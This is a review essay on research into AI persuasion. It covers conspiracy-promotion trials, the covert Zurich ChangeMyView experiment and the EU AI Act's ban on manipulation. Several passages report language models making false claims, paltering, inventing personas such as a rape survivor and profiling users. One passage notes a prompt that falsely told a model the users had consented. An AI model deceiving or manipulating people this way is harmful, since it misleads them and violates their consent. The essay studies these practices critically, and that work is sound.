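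A flattering interpretation of these results is that people change their minds when given good evidence. Facts persuaded people more than stories or appeals to values did. Removing the facts weakened the effect, but removing the rapport did not. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found much the same in spoken conversations about feminism with 616 people. The AI flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how they experienced the conversation but not how far their opinions moved. This pattern resembles the central route to persuasion.

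The less flattering interpretation is that people respond to statements that look like evidence. Information density measures how many claims a model makes, regardless of whether they are true or support the conclusion. A person who hears 25 claims in nine minutes cannot look them up. Even with a written text in front of them, Dutch students who read about the oral exam seldom mentioned the flaws in it. In the UK trial, the changes that made the models less accurate did not make them less persuasive. According to Nature Asia (2025), the election models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the models had been told to be truthful.

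Science News states in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that AIs are equally persuasive when telling the truth or lying. The UK and election trials can't establish this, because their accurate and inaccurate conversations also differed in the model, the instruction or the candidate. To isolate the effect of truth, an experiment must have the same model argue both sides of the same kind of question, when only one side is true.

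### The same model for and against a false theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran this experiment with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, and their average belief in it was about 55 out of 100. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false. The researchers randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory. Both belief-change columns in the table show how many points people moved towards the side the model argued for. The last column covers conversations in which the model argued for the theory.

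| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two studies, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them, but it made far more false claims when promoting them. If participants had noticed and discounted these claims, debunking should have had a clear advantage. Participants in these studies also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger. With safeguards removed, GPT-4o scored 4.11 out of 5 when promoting the theory and 3.84 when debunking it. (An analysis pooling all four studies gives the debunking model better overall ratings,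 which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) Participants may have rated the AI more generously when it took their suspicions seriously. Whatever the reason, judged acceptability and normative quality went in opposite directions here.

The models that made more false claims were not more persuasive either. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 when promoting the theories, and it shifted people's beliefs at least as much. The prompt allowed these newer models to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received the same prompt but mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

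The truthful version of GPT-4o provides the best evidence that the quality of the available arguments and facts still matters. Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it was on. Debunking worked about as well as with the standard model, but the effect of promoting a theory fell by nearly two-thirds. Part of this drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model declined to argue for the theory, often ending up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, it rose by roughly 8 points on average, compared with 11.9 for the standard model, so the accuracy requirement made promotion about a third less effective even when the model complied. The comparison is not quite fair, since the model may have complied more often when a theory had some facts in its favour. An analysis that tried to correct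 for this still found promotion less effective than debunking, by 3.1 points (p = 0.045).

A gain of 8 points from mostly accurate statements is still considerable. The model could emphasise suspicious details, leave out their ordinary explanation, or put two facts side by side to suggest a connection. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch it. Arguing that Alex's car will halt without mentioning the batteries Alex changes at home misleads in the same way.

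Two results suggest that the truth still has some advantage. Debunking with the unguarded GPT-4o moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion, although the averages were similar. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and the researchers also told people that the first AI had misled them. People who talk to a dishonest chatbot outside a study may get no such disclosure or correction.

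On balance, the experiment suggests that people respond to what looks like good evidence but rarely have the means to tell whether it is. This doesn't make them irrational, since they have some reason to believe a specific, relevant figure from a system that is usually right. They seem able to notice whether an argument's premises would support its conclusion, but they can't check during a conversation whether the premises deserve acceptance. How well a persuasive AI informs its users therefore depends largely on whether its developer ensures that it is truthful, and not on the users' ability to spot false claims.

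The trial had no control group without an argument, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who talked about something else. This matters little for comparing the two sides, because random assignment makes that comparison fair. A more important limit is that all the participants started out uncertain. The experiment did not test committed sceptics, who might know enough about vaccines or the moon landing to reject an invented study.

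### Belief after each message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message from OpenAI's GPT-5, because before-and-after ratings can't show when in a conversation beliefs shift. GPT-5 argued against whichever side the person was on, usually for four turns. Topics included general claims, such as that social media are making people stupid, and decisions participants faced in their own lives, such as whether to leave a stressful job.

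Moore and colleagues sorted 84 people by how their beliefs changed over time. One group of 44 hardly changed, ending on average about 4 points closer to the model's position. The other 40 moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, then drifted partly back before settling. If this is typical, hardly anyone may move by an amount close to an average effect of ten or twenty points. A measurement taken after the first good argument would also overstate the effect that remains even a few minutes later.

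However, the sorting method divides people into as many groups as the researcher asks for, so finding two groups does not prove that there are two kinds of listener. Asking for a rating after every message may also change the result, because people like to appear consistent or may feel that each new message calls for a new answer. The study did find more change than in a control group that talked about an unrelated topic, but the printed totals imply that this group had only nine people.

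The researchers also had a language model label each message for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion among 32 people in their own study and in 750 debates from the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Logic had no clear relationship with persuasion in either. This need not conflict with the findings about facts, since a label for logical style does not count claims. The result for authority may also arise because models appeal to authority when somebody is already resisting.

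A developer might use a language model as the listener to avoid testing on people. Moore and colleagues found that an ordinary model behaved unlike people in this role. A second model rated how human the transcripts and belief changes looked, giving the simulated listener 64.7 out of 100, compared with 80.0 for real participants. They then built a listener with a small network of connected beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans supports the belief that social media make people stupid. The program splits each message into claims, identifies the beliefs each claim affects, and adjusts those beliefs and any others they support. This listener scored 81.3. The comparison relies on an AI judge, but it suggests that a graph can still help predict persuasion if it represents what a listener believes instead of which arguments win.

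### From paid surveys to ordinary life

Nearly all these participants were paid volunteers from survey websites who knew they were talking to an AI for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education and got almost the same results, but reweighting on those traits can't correct for any difference between participants and other people in their willingness to sit through a political argument. According to Nature Asia, the people in the election trials also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have put them on guard or let them guess what answer the researchers expected.

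A control group does not fully remove that second problem, because only the people who hear an argument can guess which way they are supposed to move. Costello and colleagues reply that their participants did not simply play along. People in the fourth study rated their belief, wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it from Claude, Gemini or Grok, the share rose by less than 9 points, even though these models had on average changed beliefs about as much in either direction. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and the share fell by 20.8 points. People who only wanted to please the researchers would presumably have done so on both measures, although the posts were only mock ones.

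People's actions may depend on different factors from their stated attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI can change behaviour, such as signing a petition, but that the conversations that changed attitudes most did not change behaviour most. In its second study, how much people said they had learned strongly predicted attitude change (a correlation of 0.85) but did not predict behaviour (−0.16). Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among the most effective approaches for changing attitudes and the least effective for changing behaviour. The reported p-values suggest that the correlations were calculated across only about eight conditions, so a moderate relationship with behaviour could still exist. If the result holds, information density explains how an AI wins agreement in a survey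 much better than it explains how an AI would get somebody to act.

The largest difference between a survey and ordinary life may be how much attention people pay. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an AI covertly argued about universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, when conversations offered an opening. The researchers chose the subject partly because they expected many openings, but the effect over eight weeks was small. In a separate survey experiment, 1,406 people had one open conversation with an AI, either about basic income or about an unrelated topic. The conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The two designs differ in secrecy as well as attention, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues had anticipated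 the problem in their own trial, noting that long, information-dense conversations work best and that few people may choose to have them.

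## The covert AI experiment on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know that they were talking to an AI or taking part in a study. Participants in most of the large trials of language models knew both. The researchers ran accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where posters award a delta to a reply that changes their view, and had language models write the replies, some of which included invented life stories. The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers agreed not to publish. The replies' delta rates are hard to interpret, but the case shows several ways of wronging a listener that have little to do with the quality of the argument.

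### How the accounts worked

The researchers described their method in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A language model first discarded posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and the models used these guesses as well as the post.
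- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after training on comments that had won deltas in the past.

For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model acting as judge picked one in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

In the instructions for guessing posters' traits, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The users did not know about the study.

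The accounts also claimed experiences that no program can have. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the post that revealed the experiment, lists an AI posing as a rape victim, one acting as a trauma counsellor, and one posing as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment began "I'm a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape" and gave the supposed victim's age and details of the abuser. The researchers' rules allowed these stories because, as Willison points out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the prompt forbade the models to lie about facts but let them make up a persona.

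Invented identities were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 comments from an archive that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The model labeled 42.9% of the comments as making a first-person claim to some identity and 64.7% as appealing to personal experience. It also labeled 46.1% as referring to other people's identity, but that includes mentions of groups such as teenagers or American tourists, not just remarks about the poster.

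### What the delta rates can show

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. The human baseline in the table covers people's direct replies to posters.

| Type of reply | Won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

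Random assignment makes the comparison among the three AI conditions fair. If the groups were about equal in size, personalised replies won roughly two more deltas than generic ones, too small a difference to show that profiling helped. The sample was too small to rule out a benefit of several percentage points, but much larger trials have found that personal information adds little to persuasiveness. Replies from the model trained on winning comments did worse than the other two, and this difference is probably not due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that training models on earlier successful conversations made them almost no more persuasive.

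The comparison with people drew more attention because the draft concludes that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. However, the researchers did not randomly assign posts to receive human or AI replies. People choose which posts to answer and may write a quick reply for fun, whereas every AI comment had beaten 15 others in a tournament. The AI may also have benefited from replying quickly, since early replies win more deltas, but the draft reports that the results held after adjusting for speed.

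Discarding more than half of the posts could also have raised the AI's success rate, if posters who delete a discussion are less likely to have awarded a delta in it. But even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, about 6.6% of the AI comments would have succeeded, more than twice the human baseline. So the AI comments probably did better than the typical human reply, though by how much is uncertain.

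Even a reliable lead would not show how many people changed their minds because of the AI. Other users were answering the same posts, often with similar points, so a poster who gave the AI a delta might otherwise have given one to somebody else. The researchers could have measured the AI's effect by leaving a random group of posts without an AI reply and comparing how many posters in each group awarded a delta to anyone.

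The design also can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the invented stories. A poster who awarded a delta to the AI posing as a rape survivor may have been responding to reasoning anyone could have offered, or to the belief that the writer had lived through the events. No condition banned personas or disclosed that the writer was an AI, so the experiment cannot show that inventing personas or concealing the AI was necessary to persuade people.

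The draft adds that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, and presents this as a sign that networks of bots could blend into online communities. This is weak evidence. The moderators had to explain in their announcement that one of the forum's rules would not stop people from discussing the fake accounts there, so users who had suspicions may have kept them to themselves. Reddit also caught many of the accounts. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts and that within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 from other users.

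### The researchers' defence and the response

The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025. They described it as a test in "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also said they had checked every comment by hand for harm.

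After the moderators' announcement, the researchers defended themselves on the forum. They argued that earlier studies had mostly used paid volunteers in artificial settings, and that experiments with consent "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts". People targeted by a malicious operator would also be unaware, they said, so "an unaware setting was necessary". They called their 10 to 15 comments a day negligible on a forum that gets about 7,000.

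The manual check was a weaker safeguard than it seems. According to Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications*, the researchers' registered plan was to review each comment "before or shortly after" it appeared. Reviewing a comment after publication can only limit the harm it does. The plan also grouped comments that mentioned being AI-generated with ethically problematic ones, so the reviewers were protecting the experiment's secrecy as well as the forum's users.

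The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI", they wrote, calling the forum "a decidedly human space". They objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their ethics application to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. They also argued that the study was unnecessary, since OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That approach would have avoided experimenting on the users, but researchers can't use an archive to see how a poster would react to a new reply.

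Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. In The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025), Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than twenty years, says no other violation she had seen was nearly as bad. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people on the forum will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose without that trust.

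The university changed its position. It first told the moderators that it had issued the principal investigator a formal warning, but that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the project yielded important insights at minimal risk. Later it stressed that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Such advice is not binding, and according to Retraction Watch, the researchers did not follow it. The committee said it would review future projects more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on them.

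According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were therefore responsible. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not yet opened a formal investigation, partly because it was unclear whom to investigate.

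The researchers at first refused the moderators' request not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that within days of the announcement they agreed not to publish, issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology", and said they had permanently stopped using the data. They have stayed anonymous. One of them told a colleague that they were getting dozens of death threats.

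Research ethics allows some studies without consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), accepts them when the risk is low, no other method can answer the question and the knowledge is worth having. The researchers must then tell people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that research in a community also needs the consent of whoever has authority there. The Zurich researchers had an argument that they met the first set of conditions, but none for going without the moderators' consent, since telling the moderators in confidence would not have alerted posters. Their only reason for not asking seems to be that the moderators might refuse.

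### Four risks and the quality of the argument

Even if every AI comment had been a perfectly acceptable argument, with true and relevant premises that supported the conclusion and answered every known objection, only some of the wrongs in the case would have been avoided.

Concealing that the comments came from an AI would have been wrong even if the arguments had been good. One comment argued that the United States is well suited to public transport, citing the rail networks of China and Russia. A reader can judge that argument without knowing who wrote it, so the concealment need not have led anyone to a worse belief. But posters had come to the forum to talk to people. They put time into explaining themselves and answering replies, which they might not have chosen to do if they had known they were talking to a program.

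*False personal testimony* is different because it is a flaw in the argument itself. "This happened to me" is a premise, and if it is false, the argument fails the normative standard. Requiring arguments to be acceptable in that sense would therefore prevent the wrong completely, including the insult to the people whose experiences the AI imitated. Requiring only formal acceptability would not prevent it, because no other user has evidence against an invented memory, so the memory would probably stand unattacked in an argument graph and count as accepted. The prompt had a similar flaw, since it banned lies about facts but allowed made-up experiences, as if the poster would not rely on those experiences as facts.

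The wrong in *profiling* happens before anyone writes the argument. If a program has searched a poster's comment history for signs of ethnicity and politics, the poster has a complaint even if the reply is excellent or the researchers never post it. Profiling can also make acceptable arguments misleading, because the operator can choose the considerations that suit the reader and leave out the others. Asking people what matters to them, as the chatbot for meat eaters did, is less intrusive. In the Zurich experiment, profiling gave the researchers no detectable advantage.

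A large number of comments can do harm even if no single comment does. On a forum, people reasonably take many replies from many accounts as a sign that many people have thought about a question and agree. If one operator runs all the accounts, the agreement is fake, however good each reply is. Repetition can also distort the results of some gradual semantics. Under the categoriser, a claim with one unattacked attacker has a strength of 0.5. If ten accounts post the same objection and a program counts each post as a separate argument, the strength falls to 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.09. Dung's theory rejects the claim whether it has one such attacker or ten.

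The researchers were right that their experiment was small, at about one comment in 500. It also did not push opinion in any one direction, because each reply opposed whatever view the poster held. But they had automated everything except the review of replies, so an operator who skipped that step could have run many more accounts, all arguing for the same side.

### Whether telling people changes the effect

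The researchers' defence depends partly on the assumption that people respond differently when they know an AI is arguing with them. Most experiments that have tested this found little or no difference.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how much participants' attitudes changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

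*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) went further by testing whether any effect of an AI label was small enough to dismiss. After people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 if the chatbot was labelled as an AI and by 12.6 points if it was not. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points, and the test ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% recalled it afterwards. The label also had no meaningful effect on how manipulative they found the chatbot.

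Talking with an AI likewise reduces people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognise it as an AI, as in a trial with 955 people described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

By contrast, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that AI debaters swayed people more noticeably in spoken debates when the listeners did not know that an AI was involved. Listeners may assume more strongly than readers that they are dealing with a human, so finding out otherwise could affect them more, but the study does not establish this.

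Participants in all these experiments had agreed to read a message or hold a conversation, whereas forum users like those in the Zurich case can ignore a labelled account. A small field test on YouTube suggests that some would. In *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), an openly labelled AI account posted fact-checks under videos about dieting and the "manosphere". Some of its comments started real discussions, but one user answered "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and left. YouTube also removed many of the early comments, possibly because they contained links or a disclosure that a bot wrote them. A label may therefore reduce an AI's influence by reducing the number of people who engage with it, even if the argument is no less persuasive to those who do.

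Some people might stop reading when they see an AI label, and that would be consent working as intended. Even if labels make no difference to people who read on, that doesn't justify leaving them out, because people are entitled to decide whom they argue with. Similarly, a surgeon must ask for consent even from a patient who would have agreed anyway. The finding also weakens the case for secrecy, since researchers can learn much of what they want to know from people who have been told if disclosure hardly changes persuasion. The Zurich team could not have relied on this, because most of the evidence appeared after their experiment had ended.

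The label experiments also show that telling people an arguer is an AI does little to protect them from being persuaded. The label does not show what the AI's operator wants. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing persuasive *intent* does reduce persuasion. Intent seems more useful to know, since people who hear that a system is trying to change their minds have a reason to ask what it has left out. But such a warning may also make them discount good arguments.

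### A second agent that pretends to be convinced

Even full disclosure about the arguer would not cover influence from someone else in the conversation. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, studied this with 480 people in Japan. A GPT-4.1 agent spent five turns encouraging each participant to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second AI agent, Yuu, was in the chat as another listener and began as a sceptic. In two of these groups, the program switched Yuu's instructions in the third turn so that it appeared persuaded, regardless of what the persuader had said. In the other group, Yuu stayed unconvinced. Some participants had chatted with Yuu about everyday habits beforehand.

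Attitude change was the difference between people's current eating habits and how they wanted to eat afterwards, each rated on a five-point scale. The table compares each group with people who talked to the persuader alone, using the differences Sasaki and Inaba report.

| Yuu's behaviour | Attitude change compared with no Yuu | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly chat, then convinced | +0.27 | no |
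| No chat, then convinced | −0.16 | no |
| Friendly chat, stayed unconvinced | −0.36 | yes |

After a friendly chat, people moved 0.625 points further when the second agent, Yuu, was convinced than when it was not, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not move significantly further with a convinced Yuu than with no second agent. More than half of the gap came from the unconvinced Yuu reducing how far people moved. People therefore followed the apparent reaction of a fellow listener in either direction, but it is less clear that a developer would gain by staging agreement.

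After the conversation, participants also rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn. Their acceptance rose sharply in the third turn when Yuu gave in, but not when it kept resisting. Some of this rise was probably recovery, because Yuu's early doubts had kept acceptance lower than in the group without Yuu. Yuu may also have given reasons for agreeing, such as that small changes feel manageable, so its influence may not have been pure conformity.

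When a friend hears the same case and is convinced, that is some evidence that the case is good, because the friend could have rejected it. Yuu's agreement was no evidence, because it was programmed in advance and Yuu does not eat. Even if the persuader's arguments had been flawless, the staging would have misled people about how another listener had judged them. The chat already introduced Yuu as a "dialogue agent", so an AI label would not have helped, and participants would have needed to know that its change of mind was scripted.

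## Rules, tests and design limits against manipulation

A health chatbot that chooses arguments by what its users fear could wrong them in several of the ways already described, so it makes a good test case for the available safeguards. Suppose a company in the European Union offers such a chatbot to smokers. Tom, who is 61, mentions that his father died of lung cancer. The chatbot infers that Tom is afraid of dying the same way and picks arguments that it expects to work on that fear. Three versions of the chatbot use the fear differently:

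- The *open* version tells Tom that it wants him to quit and that it chooses arguments by what worries him. It gives accurate figures about smoking and lung cancer.
- The *alarmist* version also wants him to quit, but falsely tells him that his father's death makes his own almost certain if he smokes for another year.
- The *sales* version makes the same false claim to sell him a herbal supplement, which it tells him to take instead of the inhaler his doctor prescribed.

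### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which a system must meet:

1. Somebody places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
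3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision those people would not otherwise have taken.
4. That behaviour causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the techniques, the behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. On the Commission's reading, the Act would probably apply to the three versions as follows.

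| Condition | Open | Alarmist | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the market or in use | yes | yes | yes |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | no | yes | yes |
| Appreciably impairs an informed decision | no | probably | probably |
| Significant harm likely | no | no | yes |
| Banned under Article 5(1)(a) | no | probably not | probably |

The Act does not define manipulative techniques, but the Commission interprets them as techniques that aim to influence behaviour in ways that undermine a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. One of its examples, which is close to Tom's case, is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them, to the point of causing significant harm.

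The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human raters give it better feedback when it uses them. A developer who tunes a chatbot for agreement therefore can't escape the ban by saying that nobody asked it to manipulate. The Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

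Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. A language model that occasionally generates false information may not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. But the Commission limits this exception to systems that are neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts, such as health. The company behind Tom's chatbot would therefore have a weaker excuse for invented facts than the provider of a general chatbot.

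Part of the third condition applies to any successful persuasion. If Tom quits because of the open version, he has also made a decision he would not otherwise have made. The versions differ in whether they impair his ability to decide. Authorities would normally ask how the technique affects an average member of the targeted group, but the Commission allows them to consider a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised. The Commission also draws on consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. Misleading people with carefully chosen true statements could therefore count, in principle.

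Most of the difficult cases depend on the harm involved. The Commission considers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and weighs its severity, scale and duration, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the affected people are. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies regardless of intent if the provider could reasonably expect users to follow this advice and suffer something like a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions.

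In a contrasting example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The Commission concludes that significant harm is unlikely, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the long-term benefits outweigh it. By the same reasoning, the alarmist version could lie to Tom about his chances of survival without breaching Article 5, unless the lie caused him serious psychological harm.

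Few philosophers would accept that deception is unobjectionable just because it is harmless or beneficial. The high threshold for harm makes more sense as a limit on punishment, since breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's largest fines and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. Other laws cover some of the cases the ban leaves out. EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, so it could apply to a company that used the alarmist version to sell nicotine patches. It is less clearly suited to a free chatbot from a public health service.

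### Fear as a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. The harm must again be significant, but authorities don't have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people in these groups may already be less able to make such decisions or to protect themselves.

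Tom's fear is not on this list. The Commission excludes loneliness and grievances because anybody may experience them, and it would probably exclude a common fear of cancer for the same reason. The provision could cover Tom because of his age if the chatbot exploited reduced cognitive capacity, which the Commission mentions in connection with older people. It would more clearly cover a user with a long-term mental impairment. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

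Exploiting an ordinary fear can still count as a manipulative technique under Article 5(1)(a), but Tom, or an authority acting on his complaint, would then have to show how the technique impaired his decision.

### What counts as lawful persuasion

The European Commission accepts that lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, so a chatbot may mention cancer to a frightened smoker. But it expects a persuasive system to explain its objectives and how it works, provide relevant and accurate information, and help people evaluate that information. People should know about the attempt to influence them and be free to accept or refuse it. Analysing customers' emotions with their knowledge to improve customer support is not manipulation, but a shop manipulates customers if it secretly detects their emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

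This test is stricter than checking whether each sentence is true. If the open version stopped telling Tom that it chooses arguments based on his fears, its figures would still be accurate, but it would no longer be open about how it works. It would be hard to classify, and the ban probably still wouldn't cover it, because quitting does Tom no harm.

The Commission also distinguishes manipulation, which often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, from persuasion, which aligns the interests of both. This distinction is less useful here because a health chatbot can deceive people entirely for their own good. Consent is a better guide to whether its methods are acceptable. The Commission allows a language-learning program to use subliminal techniques if it operates openly and its users freely agree to them. Tom could similarly agree to a chatbot that tries to frighten him out of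 smoking, but his agreement would not cover false claims about his risk.

### Telling users that they face an AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) limits this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify. A health chatbot open to the public can't safely rely on the exception, because its users will include people who are less familiar with AI.

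The company would have to tell Tom that he is talking to an AI by the start of the first conversation. A line in the terms and conditions or an ambiguous label such as "assistant" is not enough. One prominent notice is enough for most chatbots, but the Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier contexts, such as health advice and conversations with people in emotional distress. Tom's conversations could be both. The chatbot must also identify itself as an AI whenever he asks.

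None of this requires the company to tell Tom that the chatbot chooses arguments by his fears. The Act separately requires that people be told about emotion recognition, but defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A chatbot that infers fear from typed words would probably fall outside that definition. Even where the duty applies, the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people do not have to be told the system's purpose.

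The rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or purchases, come closer to requiring disclosure of a motive. The European Commission says these agents must say whom they are acting for. If the sales version contacted a pharmacy to cancel Tom's inhaler, the pharmacist should learn that it was an AI and whom it represented. It would be more useful for Tom to learn that a supplement company pays for his health advice.

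In the earlier experiments, disclosing an AI's identity barely reduced its persuasiveness, but disclosing its intent to persuade did reduce it. Article 50(1) therefore mainly protects people's right to know whom they are talking to. The Commission says that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful, so a clearly labelled chatbot can still breach Article 5.

The Act's transparency duties do not apply to systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research. For example, the Commission says that researchers studying whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation need not reveal which is which. A covert experiment like the one on ChangeMyView might therefore fall outside Article 50 if it took place in the EU, although data protection law and research ethics would still apply.

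### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The duties in Article 50, including the requirement that chatbots identify themselves, began to apply on the same day. The only exception was that providers had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market.

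A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for Article 50 are €15 million or 3%.

Who would investigate Tom's chatbot depends on who made it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office is responsible if the same company provides both the chatbot and the underlying general-purpose model, or if the chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other cases, including a chatbot that a small health company builds on another firm's model. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that researchers are concerned this decentralised arrangement could make enforcement uneven.

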